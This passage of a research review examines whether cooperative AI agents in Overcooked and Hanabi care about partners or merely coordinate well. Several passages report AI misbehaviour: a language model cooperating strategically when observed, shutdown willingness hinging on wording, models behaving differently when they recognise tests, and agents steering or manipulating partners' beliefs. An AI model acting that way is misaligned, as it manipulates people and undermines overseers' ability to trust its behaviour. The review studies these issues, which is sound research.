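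*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) uses individual rewards of this kind to produce varied behaviour that people can control. Each agent receives its own bonus or penalty for delivering soup, plating it or adding onions, on top of the shared reward. Rewards like these make θ matter during training, but they also push the agent to pursue its own bonus, so they seem more likely to favour egoism than concern.

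### What the score leaves out

So far, R has stood for everything the partner gets out of the game. For a human partner, it is only a proxy, because people also care how much effort a task takes, whether they enjoy it, and whether they can make their own choices.

McDonald and Gonzalez tested the last of these with 116 people, who earned a bonus for each dish. Before some rounds of Overcooked, participants could tell their partner to favour or avoid delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. In other rounds, they could see the partner's settings but not change them, and in the rest they could do neither. Even after adjusting for the score, participants rated the partner they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two.

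In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. But participants had only a few rounds to learn which settings worked, so some may have guessed wrong.

People's choice of partner also depends on more than points. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a mixed-motive game called Coins, in which a player who picks up a coin of the other player's colour gains points but makes the other player lose points. In one experiment, 301 people played a round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did, though only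 perceived warmth had a clear effect. Agents with an orientation of 45° also seemed warmer to people than agents at 0°.

Some Overcooked researchers now ask players about these things directly. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six kinds of agent and rated each on several qualities, including how often it got in their way and how frustrating it was.

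The formula shows why this matters. Suppose the person's real payoff is R + H, where H is everything the score omits. If the agent's own payoff is still R, its utility is:

U = (cos θ + sin θ)R + sin(θ) × H

An egoist gives H no weight, because sin 0° is zero. An agent with a positive θ will give up some R to increase H if it knows about H. But an agent trained only on the score may never have learned that its partner has any interests besides soup. It could give its "partner's payoff" heavy weight and still neglect the partner's other interests.

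### Five tests

The table lists five situations in which caring and skill should lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | If the agent has a prosocial disposition | If it has only coordination competence |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs conflict | It gives up some reward to spare its partner a larger loss | It takes the higher reward unless its partner can retaliate |
| The partner wants something the score omits | It accommodates the wish, even if the score falls somewhat | It accommodates the wish only if that raises the score |
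| Covert steering would pay | It avoids steering that would leave its partner worse off | It steers whenever that raises the expected score |
| A bystander bears the cost | It accepts a lower score to avoid or reduce the harm | It ignores the harm |
| The partner is no longer useful | It still helps if its partner wants help | It stops helping once any habit has faded |

An agent can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason. When payoffs conflict, for example, it may cooperate because it expects something in return. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) suggest changing only whether others will find out what the agent did. Its concern for its partner should be the same whether or not others find out, so any change in behaviour points to a concern for reputation.

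For the second test, the agent must be able to ignore the partner's wish without losing points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score but some people prefer to cook tomatoes. Agents trained by earlier methods put onions in with the tomatoes, which spoiled the soup. Yu and colleagues trained an agent that could help with tomato soup. They rewarded it only for the task score, and helping with tomato soup is the best way to score when a partner insists on tomatoes, so its help doesn't show that it cares what the partner wants.

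The steering test works only if the steering harms the partner, because a caring agent would also put a plate where its partner will use it. A better test would be whether the agent blocks a corridor so that its partner always gets the dull job, as long as the partner minds doing it.

The bystander test measures how far an agent's concern extends. An agent that makes sacrifices for its partner but ignores bystanders may still care about its partner. In the final test, as with the partner in the storeroom, the main alternative explanation is habit.

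Failure doesn't show that an agent is indifferent either, because it may not have noticed what the other person wants. A tester first has to establish that the agent can recognise this. The payoffs must also matter to the agent. For a cook trained from scratch, a payoff of 12 means nothing unless it stands for something that training rewarded, such as extra soup. It is even less clear what would count as a payoff for a language model. Perrault and Wilder suggest relying on the model's willingness to role-play, training it to want a fictional currency, or letting it choose between kinds of work that it already tends to prefer.

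The researchers tried some of these ideas on three recent language models. Each model had to earn credits to pay its own running costs and could choose work that benefited itself or another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every other model, and its behavior changed little when future partners could see its record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits when its record was public, which suggests that some of its cooperation was strategic. The models' combined credit total would have hidden this difference.

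GPT-5.6 Sol was also far more willing to let itself be shut down for the benefit of a copy when the prompt called the copy its "continuation" than when it called it a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise the same. Perrault and Wilder treat this as evidence of concern that depends on how close the other model seems, since the practical benefits of cooperating were identical. It could also mean that the model's choices depend heavily on wording, and they accept that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models behave. Their experiment involved no people, so it can't show how these models would treat a human partner.

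### The case against relying on the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest way to make payoffs conflict is to have an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to tell us how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

Such games may be too simple for the results to carry over to messier situations. In more complex scenarios, however, it is harder to tell whether an agent is uncooperative or just bad at reasoning. Changes in wording can also alter what a language model does, even when the game stays the same. The classic games have probably appeared in its training data, so a model may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and behave differently than it would in an unfamiliar setting.

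The foundation also thinks that current language models pursue goals too weakly for these games to be informative. A model may cooperate because it has not worked out that betrayal would benefit it more, and a more capable successor might work this out. Finally, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a textbook dilemma is easy to recognise.

Recent experiments support several of these objections. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the six money choices that Murphy and colleagues devised for people. Reversing the order of the options changed the measured angle. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a human participant would choose. People are much more consistent.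 When Murphy and colleagues retested 46 people a week later, 41 stayed in the same category.

The models' angles also did not predict how they played a game in which two players take turns either stopping to take the larger share or letting the pot grow. Yet models generally became less likely to stop when the prompt gave them a more prosocial profile. The models could play a generous character without having a stable orientation of their own. Saponara and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the results may differ with it on.

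Test awareness is hard to rule out because models don't always mention it. In one version of their experiment, Perrault and Wilder told models that they were being evaluated. Even then, Claude Fable 5.1 referred to a test or simulation in only 29% of its responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did.

These objections don't apply equally to every agent. A small network trained from scratch in Overcooked hasn't been trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma and has no concept of an evaluation. But it may still make mistakes when the payoffs are unfamiliar, and its behaviour in one simple game may not carry over to another.

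The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying separate properties of agents instead of judging whole games as cooperative or uncooperative. Some research would measure how strongly agents have a property, and other research would establish how that property affects the outcomes of their interactions. For example, language models that shared a limited resource used it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

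The foundation's list of properties covers motives, understanding oneself and others, communication and commitment, social norms, and strategy. It places altruism among the motives and theory of mind under understanding others, so an agent could score high on one and low on the other. Researchers can also test a single property with many tasks, some of which may be harder to recognise as tests. The results will depend on how researchers define each property, and the foundation admits that a badly chosen list could undermine earlier work.

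It therefore still treats simulated games as useful for checking predictions. Researchers studying co-play training could measure an agent's altruism and theory of mind before and after training, and use the results to predict whether it will choose A or B. If the agent chose differently, they would know their measurements had missed something.

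## What do agents learn from Overcooked with human-like partners?

Since 2019, researchers have tried several ways to train agents to play Overcooked well with people they have never met. They have varied the training partners and kitchens but have hardly changed what the agents are rewarded for. The agents have improved a lot, and some of the best trained without any live or recorded human play.

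### Why self-play fails in cooperative games

Carroll and colleagues used two small games to show that a human mistake helps the agent when the players compete and hurts it when they cooperate. An agent that plans for the best possible opponent has worked out the lowest score it can get, so a weaker opponent can only help it. But if it plans for the best possible partner, the score it works out is the highest it can get, and a weaker partner can only lower that score.

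Self-play also gives an agent less varied practice in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In a competitive game, a copy that finds a weakness in its opponent scores more by exploiting it, so each player keeps meeting new tactics. Once two cooperating copies have a routine that works, neither gains by changing only its own part, so they stop encountering other ways to play.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a red agent and a blue agent that earn points by standing on different green squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If red from the first pair is paired with blue from the second, both go to the same square and earn nothing.

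Cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately, exposes the same weakness in Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by self-play in each of the five standard kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves and 59 with one another.

Self-play trains an agent to maximise the score it can expect to earn together with a copy of itself in a single kitchen. Later methods also maximise an average score, but they change where the partners and kitchens come from.

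### Practising with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues took p from recordings of people. They built the practice partner and the separate stand-in human for the tests with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded play. The models were so crude that two of them could walk into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made any model that stayed in one place for three timesteps take a random action.

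The agent earned the usual shared 20 points for each soup, plus small bonuses for useful steps. These bonuses shrank to zero during training. In most kitchens, an agent that practised with the human model from the start never learned to cook well and relied on the model to earn the points. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by first training the agent with a copy of itself (self-play), then gradually replacing the copy with the human model.

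In simulation, the resulting agent did far better with the stand-in human than self-play agents did. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned how to score well with an inflexible agent, which the stand-in could not do.

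In informal observations of Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions. When it was taking a plate to a soup, however, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way. An agent that cared only about points would have reason to yield when yielding loses little time and push through when a soup is waiting, but so would a considerate cook in a hurry.

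Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their results. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population, which should cope better with variety, had the same trouble with people, though that population had only three members. They also proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether variety alone would recover most of the lost performance.

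### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested variety in partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers their networks start from, but that is enough to lead them to different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained one, the one that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished one.
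3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. They cannot adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool, meaning the policy with the highest average score across all the partners in it.

Agents did much better when their practice partners included incompetent ones. Paired with a human proxy, their teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents that had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. The size of the practice pool mattered less. With the proxy, teams delivered 8.4 soups when the pool had four agents, 10.6 when it had 32, and 10.8 when it had 128.

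Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model of human play. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every alternative, though only narrowly to the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). The human model was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had used.

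The agent's behaviour suggests why people got on with it. People stood still much of the time, which self-play agents rarely encounter in a partner, but training with the pool had prepared the new agent for this. Where there were two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

Reward alone could explain why an agent's behaviour looks thoughtful. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". The agent received 20 shared points for each soup and 1 point for each tomato put in a pot, and it earns more by going round a stationary partner than by waiting for the partner to move. Strouse and colleagues state that their method offers "no guarantees" that the agent will respect its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare.

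### Generating new partners

A fixed pool of partners has a limited number of play styles, so *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that generates new partners. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarise a player's style, and its decoder uses those numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. After training, the researchers can choose new numbers and let the decoder play, which may produce a partner that blends several recorded styles. The agent practises with a different generated partner in every game.

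The model can learn from games between simulated agents, games between people, or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues train the model on simulated games and then adjust it with a small number of human games. After that, they draw the 16 numbers mostly from the region where human games fall.

The researchers tested nine kinds of agent with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the harder Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores for seven of the nine kinds. The "varied pool" is a population of agents that earned a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

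| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Partners generated from that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Varied pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Behaviour-cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Partners generated from the varied pool and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

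Generated partners usually helped, and combining simulated and human games gave the best results in both kitchens. But in the harder kitchen, the combination's lead over the simple behaviour-cloned human could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

The behaviour-cloned human also beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues used a pool of eight agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. But cutting the pool to eight in the earlier study lowered the score with a human proxy by only about 14%, so pool size alone is unlikely to explain a twofold gap. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and different amounts of human data.

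This training used human recordings only as a guide to how people play. The agent's reward was still the shared score, which did not depend on whether the recorded players enjoyed themselves or wanted to play differently. The agent could also learn only from what its partners did. The two remaining kinds of agent relied on a pool that never discovered tomato soup, and averaged just 27 and 35 points in the harder kitchen.

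### One partner, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, but returned to self-play, so the agent's partner was again a copy of itself. They varied only the kitchen. Their program keeps only the walls of a standard kitchen and places onions, plates, pots and serving points at random. It checks that players can reach what they need and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens, and the researchers kept the five standard ones out of training.

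Training in many different kitchens can help prepare an agent for new partners. An agent that always practises in the same kitchen can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing "interact". The sequence fails if the pot is somewhere else or a partner is standing on that square. An agent that faces a different kitchen every game has to learn what onions and pots are for, and how to get around whoever is in the way. In the game with green squares, agents trained on many grids scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect player would score about 0.955.

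In the human study, 80 people played in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agents trained across kitchens had seen neither, yet they outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained in the test kitchen. They scored lower than E3T agents, which had also trained in the test kitchen. E3T makes the practice partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. In 100 other kitchens new to every agent, E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero in cross-play.

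People nevertheless rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T. These agents also collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues noticed that the agents were much better at getting out of a person's way, even though this may have lowered the score.

The agents had no experience of these kitchens, and there is no evidence that they could tell when stepping aside would lower the score. So although they seem to give up reward for their partner's sake, which is part of what a prosocial disposition requires, they may only be following a rule that loses points in some kitchens but presumably raised their scores on average over billions of timesteps of practice. Jha and colleagues themselves describe avoiding collisions as a general norm that improves performance across tasks. One way to check would be to let an agent practise in one kitchen, with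 a partner that often blocks the efficient route, until it has had ample chance to learn how many points it loses by yielding. If it then stopped yielding, it had been yielding only to score points.

The agents were rewarded only for the shared score. The researchers say nobody has established whether a similar approach could produce a machine able to harm unfamiliar people in many different situations.

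### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Varying partners and kitchens together proved difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to training across kitchens, the cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. In 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reported that a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play works.

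In the first of two training stages, several agents learn separately by self-play, each across a huge range of generated kitchens. The researchers save early, middle and late versions of six of these agents and freeze them as a partner pool, as in fictitious co-play. In the second stage, a new agent practises with partners from the pool, again across generated kitchens, so both p and k vary.

The new agent also has to predict what the game will look like one timestep later, given what it has seen so far and its own next action. The prediction depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent does better if its internal state carries information about the partner. Training maximises

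average S(a, p, k) − λ × prediction error

where λ sets how much the error counts. Without the prediction task, agents did clearly worse in cross-play.

The human test again used Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, two kitchens the new agent had not trained in. Each of the 73 participants played with all six kinds of agent in one of the two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included agents trained with fictitious co-play and with the earlier method of training across kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

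The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier did better than chance and improved as each game went on. The same method failed on an agent trained across kitchens but without varied partners. When people played with the agent, those the classifier labelled as late versions reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the labels matched reported experience only loosely.

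The agent also acts differently depending on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it is holding an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion, and the farther pot contains two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the third onion. With a weak partner, it more often walks to the farther pot and completes a soup itself. In the smallest kitchen, it tends to keep away from weak partners.

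Taking on more of the work for a beginner gets the most soup out of a team with a weak member, so it may not be kindness. The researchers say that the agent's internal state captures a partner's broad skill, not their detailed intentions. It therefore represents roughly how useful the partner will be, but there is no sign that it represents what the partner would like. Training rewarded the agent for soup and accurate predictions, and an agent could use the same predictions to steer a partner.

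Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, go further by adding a direct reward for sensitivity to partners. Their agent chooses among several learned skills and earns a bonus when each skill looks similar with different partners but is easy to tell apart from the other skills. This encourages the agent to respond to how partners behave, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether the response suits the partner. They tested the agent with human proxies and simulated partners.

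Cross-Environment Co-Play may not be the strongest method available. Its human study did not test E3T, generated partners, or the method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That method penalises practice partners for coming close to certain game states, which forces them to find other ways of making soup. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, and earns only the ordinary shared reward. In a study with 40 human participants, it scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. The study also tested E3T, generated partners and training across kitchens, but not Cross-Environment Co-Play.

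The rankings of training methods also differ between research groups. In cross-play tests by Kang and colleagues, fictitious co-play averaged 107 in Counter Circuit and training across kitchens averaged 52, but Jha and colleagues had found training across kitchens better overall.

### Why agents that never met a person play well with people

These results favour the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. Fictitious co-play, training across kitchens and Cross-Environment Co-Play used no human data, yet all three produced agents that work well with people. All three expose the agent during training to many situations it would never reach by practising with a copy of itself in one kitchen.

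Gessler and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They paired up separately trained agents, let them play, and saved every tenth state of the game. Each agent then went back to training with a copy of itself, but started its games from the saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. No agent trained with a different partner, so the agents could not have learned one another's conventions by practising together.

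Average cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, close to the 200 that agents scored there with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures to coordinate in Overcooked happen because an agent encounters an unfamiliar situation, and that the game is a poor test of deeper coordination problems. However, agents in Coordination Ring still scored 71 points less with one another than with copies of themselves, and the experiment involved no people.

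Knowing how people play still helps, at least in harder kitchens. In the study by Liang and colleagues, training with the behaviour-cloned human worked better than training with the varied pool in Multi-strategy Counter, and adding human games to simulated ones gave the highest scores. But here too, the agents are learning what people are likely to do.

An agent that has practised only with other programs has had no chance to learn what matters to people in particular. It may have learned a more general tendency to accommodate any partner, and agents trained across different kitchens do step aside in a way that fits this explanation. But an agent that handles unfamiliar situations well and aims only to deliver soup would play just as well, so the improvement is no reason to think the agents came to care about their partners.

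### When the player does not want soup

None of these studies gave the agent and the person conflicting interests. Every soup rewarded both players equally, and Strouse and colleagues also paid participants 10 cents for each dish, so the person earned more when the agent did well. The surveys come closer to the question because they capture the person's frustration, which the score leaves out. But the researchers collected the ratings after training, so the ratings could not have influenced what the agents learned. An agent could also get better ratings by avoiding collisions just to make more soup, since that would make it less annoying.

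Some people in the study by Carroll and colleagues wanted something other than a high score. Instead of cooking, they watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. The researchers removed 41 games from their main analysis, including these. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage of training with a human model over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense in a study of coordination, but they involved the players whose goals differed most from scoring points, and nobody examined whether some agents treated those players better than other agents did.

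## What do Hanabi and ad hoc teamwork show about good partners?

In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so an agent that copes with unfamiliar situations usually copes with unfamiliar people too. Hanabi players also have to interpret each other's moves, and two excellent players can fail together because they read the same hint differently. Researchers have found ways to stop agents from inventing codes that nobody else understands and to help an agent work out what kind of partner it has. These methods produce better partners without changing what training rewards. Some researchers have also asked people which partners they like, and the answers depend heavily on whether a partner can harm them in the game.

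### How a private code forms

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the fact in a hint from any convention built on it. A card that a partner calls green is certainly green, but the hint means "play this" only if both players use it that way.

In self-play, agents can learn to treat a hint as an arbitrary signal instead of using the fact it conveys. Suppose that early in training, an agent discards its first card slightly more often after a blue hint. Its partner, a copy of itself, can then score slightly more by hinting blue whenever that card is useless. Discarding the first card after a blue hint then raises the score more, and training strengthens both habits until blue means "discard your first card". Another training run could just as easily produce a different meaning.

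In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found a code like this. One of their agents hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent read the same hint as "play your second card". When these two play together, a hint meant to get rid of a useless card makes the partner play a different one blind, which may lose the team a life. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with themselves, but 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents of the same type. Bard and colleagues (2019) had also found that mixed teams of learning agents scored barely above zero.

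### Other-play

Hu and colleagues (2020) explain their remedy with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers, but nothing distinguishes those nine, so strangers who choose among them match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out, even though self-play would never pick it.

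Other-play trains an agent to maximise

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where π is the agent's policy, φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, and J is the expected score of the two policies together. In Hanabi, the labels are the colours. During training, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own way, so one player's blue may be the other's green. A code in which blue has a special meaning stops working, whereas "these cards share a colour" still makes sense to both players.

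Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents with an extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Shuffling the colours didn't eliminate every code, though. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, though in this test they kept the points they had already scored.

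### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning goes further by controlling how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. At each turn in training, the agent works out which cards it might hold as if all earlier moves had been random, so it learns from a green hint only that the card is green. It then chooses its own move assuming that both players will act sensibly from then on, so it still has a reason to give hints its partner can use.

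The 2021 paper illustrates this with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but it means "dog" in about half of the training runs and "cat" in the rest, so a pair of agents from different runs either gains 10 points or loses 10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and reliably earn 5.

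Each repetition of the process adds conventions. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a level 1 agent. Level 1 agents tend to share useful facts, so a card that the partner points out probably matters. In theory, each level has only one best policy, so separately trained agents should arrive at nearly the same conventions.

The table shows the average scores that Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 for two-player games. The last column gives the score when the partner was a model trained to imitate people on an online board game site.

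| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 points without conventions, so a large part of Hanabi can be played on facts alone. The reward was always the team's score, and the agents became far easier for strangers to understand only because the training procedure changed what they could assume about other players.

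Off-belief learning looks weaker in tests with real people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which seven agents each played with 21 people they had never met. The winner averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent. The winner was based on Kantack's own play. It rates each possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance of playing a playable card, and multiplies each factor by a weight. Kantack first adjusted the weights until the program matched Kantack's choice in 64% of 376 recorded decisions. The final agent then practised with that version as its human proxy.

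One of the 12 factors is the other player successfully playing a card. Its weight was 1.5 in the imitation of Kantack and 10 in the final agent. Tuning settled on the higher weight because it raised the score with the simulated human, and every card the partner successfully plays also earns the agent a point, so the increase need not reflect growing concern for the partner's success. The final agent gave no weight to its partner's mistakes.

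### Inferring a partner's type

Off-belief learning settles how to read hints before the game starts. An agent can also try to find out during the game what kind of partner it has. Stone and colleagues posed this wider problem of ad hoc teamwork in 2010, but early methods assumed that the agent already knew how its teammates would behave, as *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) notes. According to Mirsky and colleagues, researchers who describe teammates by type now mostly use Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a list of possible types and a degree of belief in each, revises those beliefs after every move, and chooses its own actions accordingly. The rule for revising them is:

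P(type | moves) = P(moves | type) × P(type) / total

where the total is the sum of P(moves | type) × P(type) over all the types on the list.

For example, suppose a Hanabi agent considers two types of partner. When a hint singles out a card, a convention-follower plays it 90% of the time. A literal player usually waits for more information and plays it 30% of the time. The agent begins with a 50% belief in each type. It singles out one of its partner's cards, and the partner plays it. The agent's belief that it has a convention-follower rises to:

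(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Now the partner gives a hint that singles out one of the agent's cards. Suppose both types give such hints equally often, but the card is ready to play 90% of the time if the partner follows the convention and 40% of the time if not. The chance that the card is ready is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. If a successful play is worth 1 point and losing a life is as bad as losing 2 points, playing the card has an expected value of 0.775 − 2 × 0.225 = 0.325. Without the update from its one observation of the partner, the agent would have put the chance at 0.65 and the expected value at −0.05, making the play a bad move.

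The agent's objective enters this calculation only at the end, through the values of 1 and 2, so the same inference makes the agent better at either helping or sabotaging its partner. If its reward came from making the partner lose lives, it would form the same 75% belief. It would then single out a card that is not ready, expecting the partner to play it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

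Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, used one such method for quite different purposes. In their model, each player has its own payoffs, and the agent chooses actions to maximise its own long-term payoff. They tested the method in a simulated foraging task and against visitors to a public science exhibition. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent won significantly more often than the visitors did. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper reports that it was able "to manipulate the beliefs of humans" so that both sides cooperated. The visitors benefited too, but the agent steered them towards cooperation because that maximised its own payoff.

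In this model, a type can include what the other player wants as well as how they behave. An agent can therefore know what its partner wants and use that knowledge only to predict the partner's next move. The method also depends on someone supplying a good list of types. If no type on the list resembles the partner, the agent needs another way to learn from what it observes, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add one.

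### How well agents now play Hanabi

Different research groups tested their agents with different people and different imitations of people, so their scores are hard to compare. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test. The team trained models to stand in for human players, using more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, a site for Hanabi enthusiasts. Models trained only by imitation were fragile, and one two-player model scored zero in almost 18% of games with itself. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play, almost eliminated these failures. Each entrant plays 1,000 games with the resulting human proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them.

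In the first set of two-player results, off-belief learning had the highest average score, 21.04, although it used no human data. An agent that practised with a partner trained to imitate 1,858 human games scored 19.41, and other-play scored 13.91. The proxies themselves averaged 22.76. An agent that practised with a partner trained on the organisers' entire collection of games scored 22.59, so good human data helps if there is enough of it.

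Fictitious co-play, which people preferred to competing methods in Overcooked, scored only 14.01, even though it trained with 144 versions of 36 agents. If each of those partners uses its own code, practising with them is unlikely to teach the agent the conventions people share.

These results are limited because the people whose play supplied the data all used a published collection of Hanabi conventions, which casual players may not know, and the organisers have yet to check the proxies against live play. Off-belief learning's lead here also contrasts with its modest result in the Johns Hopkins contest, where the partners were real people.

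The challenge also included a language model, DeepSeek-R1, with no special training for Hanabi. In two-player games it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the prompt described the enthusiasts' conventions, and at least half of its games ended with a score of zero. In three-player games it averaged 14.62 and beat the other entrants. However, off-belief learning did not take part, and DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games.

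*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed which cards each player could still be holding, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. When the models had to keep track of the hints themselves, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and its smaller o4-mini about 3.7 lower. These scores are not an upper limit for language models, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and much more capable ones have appeared since.

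Ramesh and colleagues tried only one pairing of different language models, but its scores did not collapse as they do when self-play agents are mixed. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the o4-mini team's average by about 1.7. The models could understand one another, perhaps because they had learned language from human text rather than inventing signals with copies of themselves.

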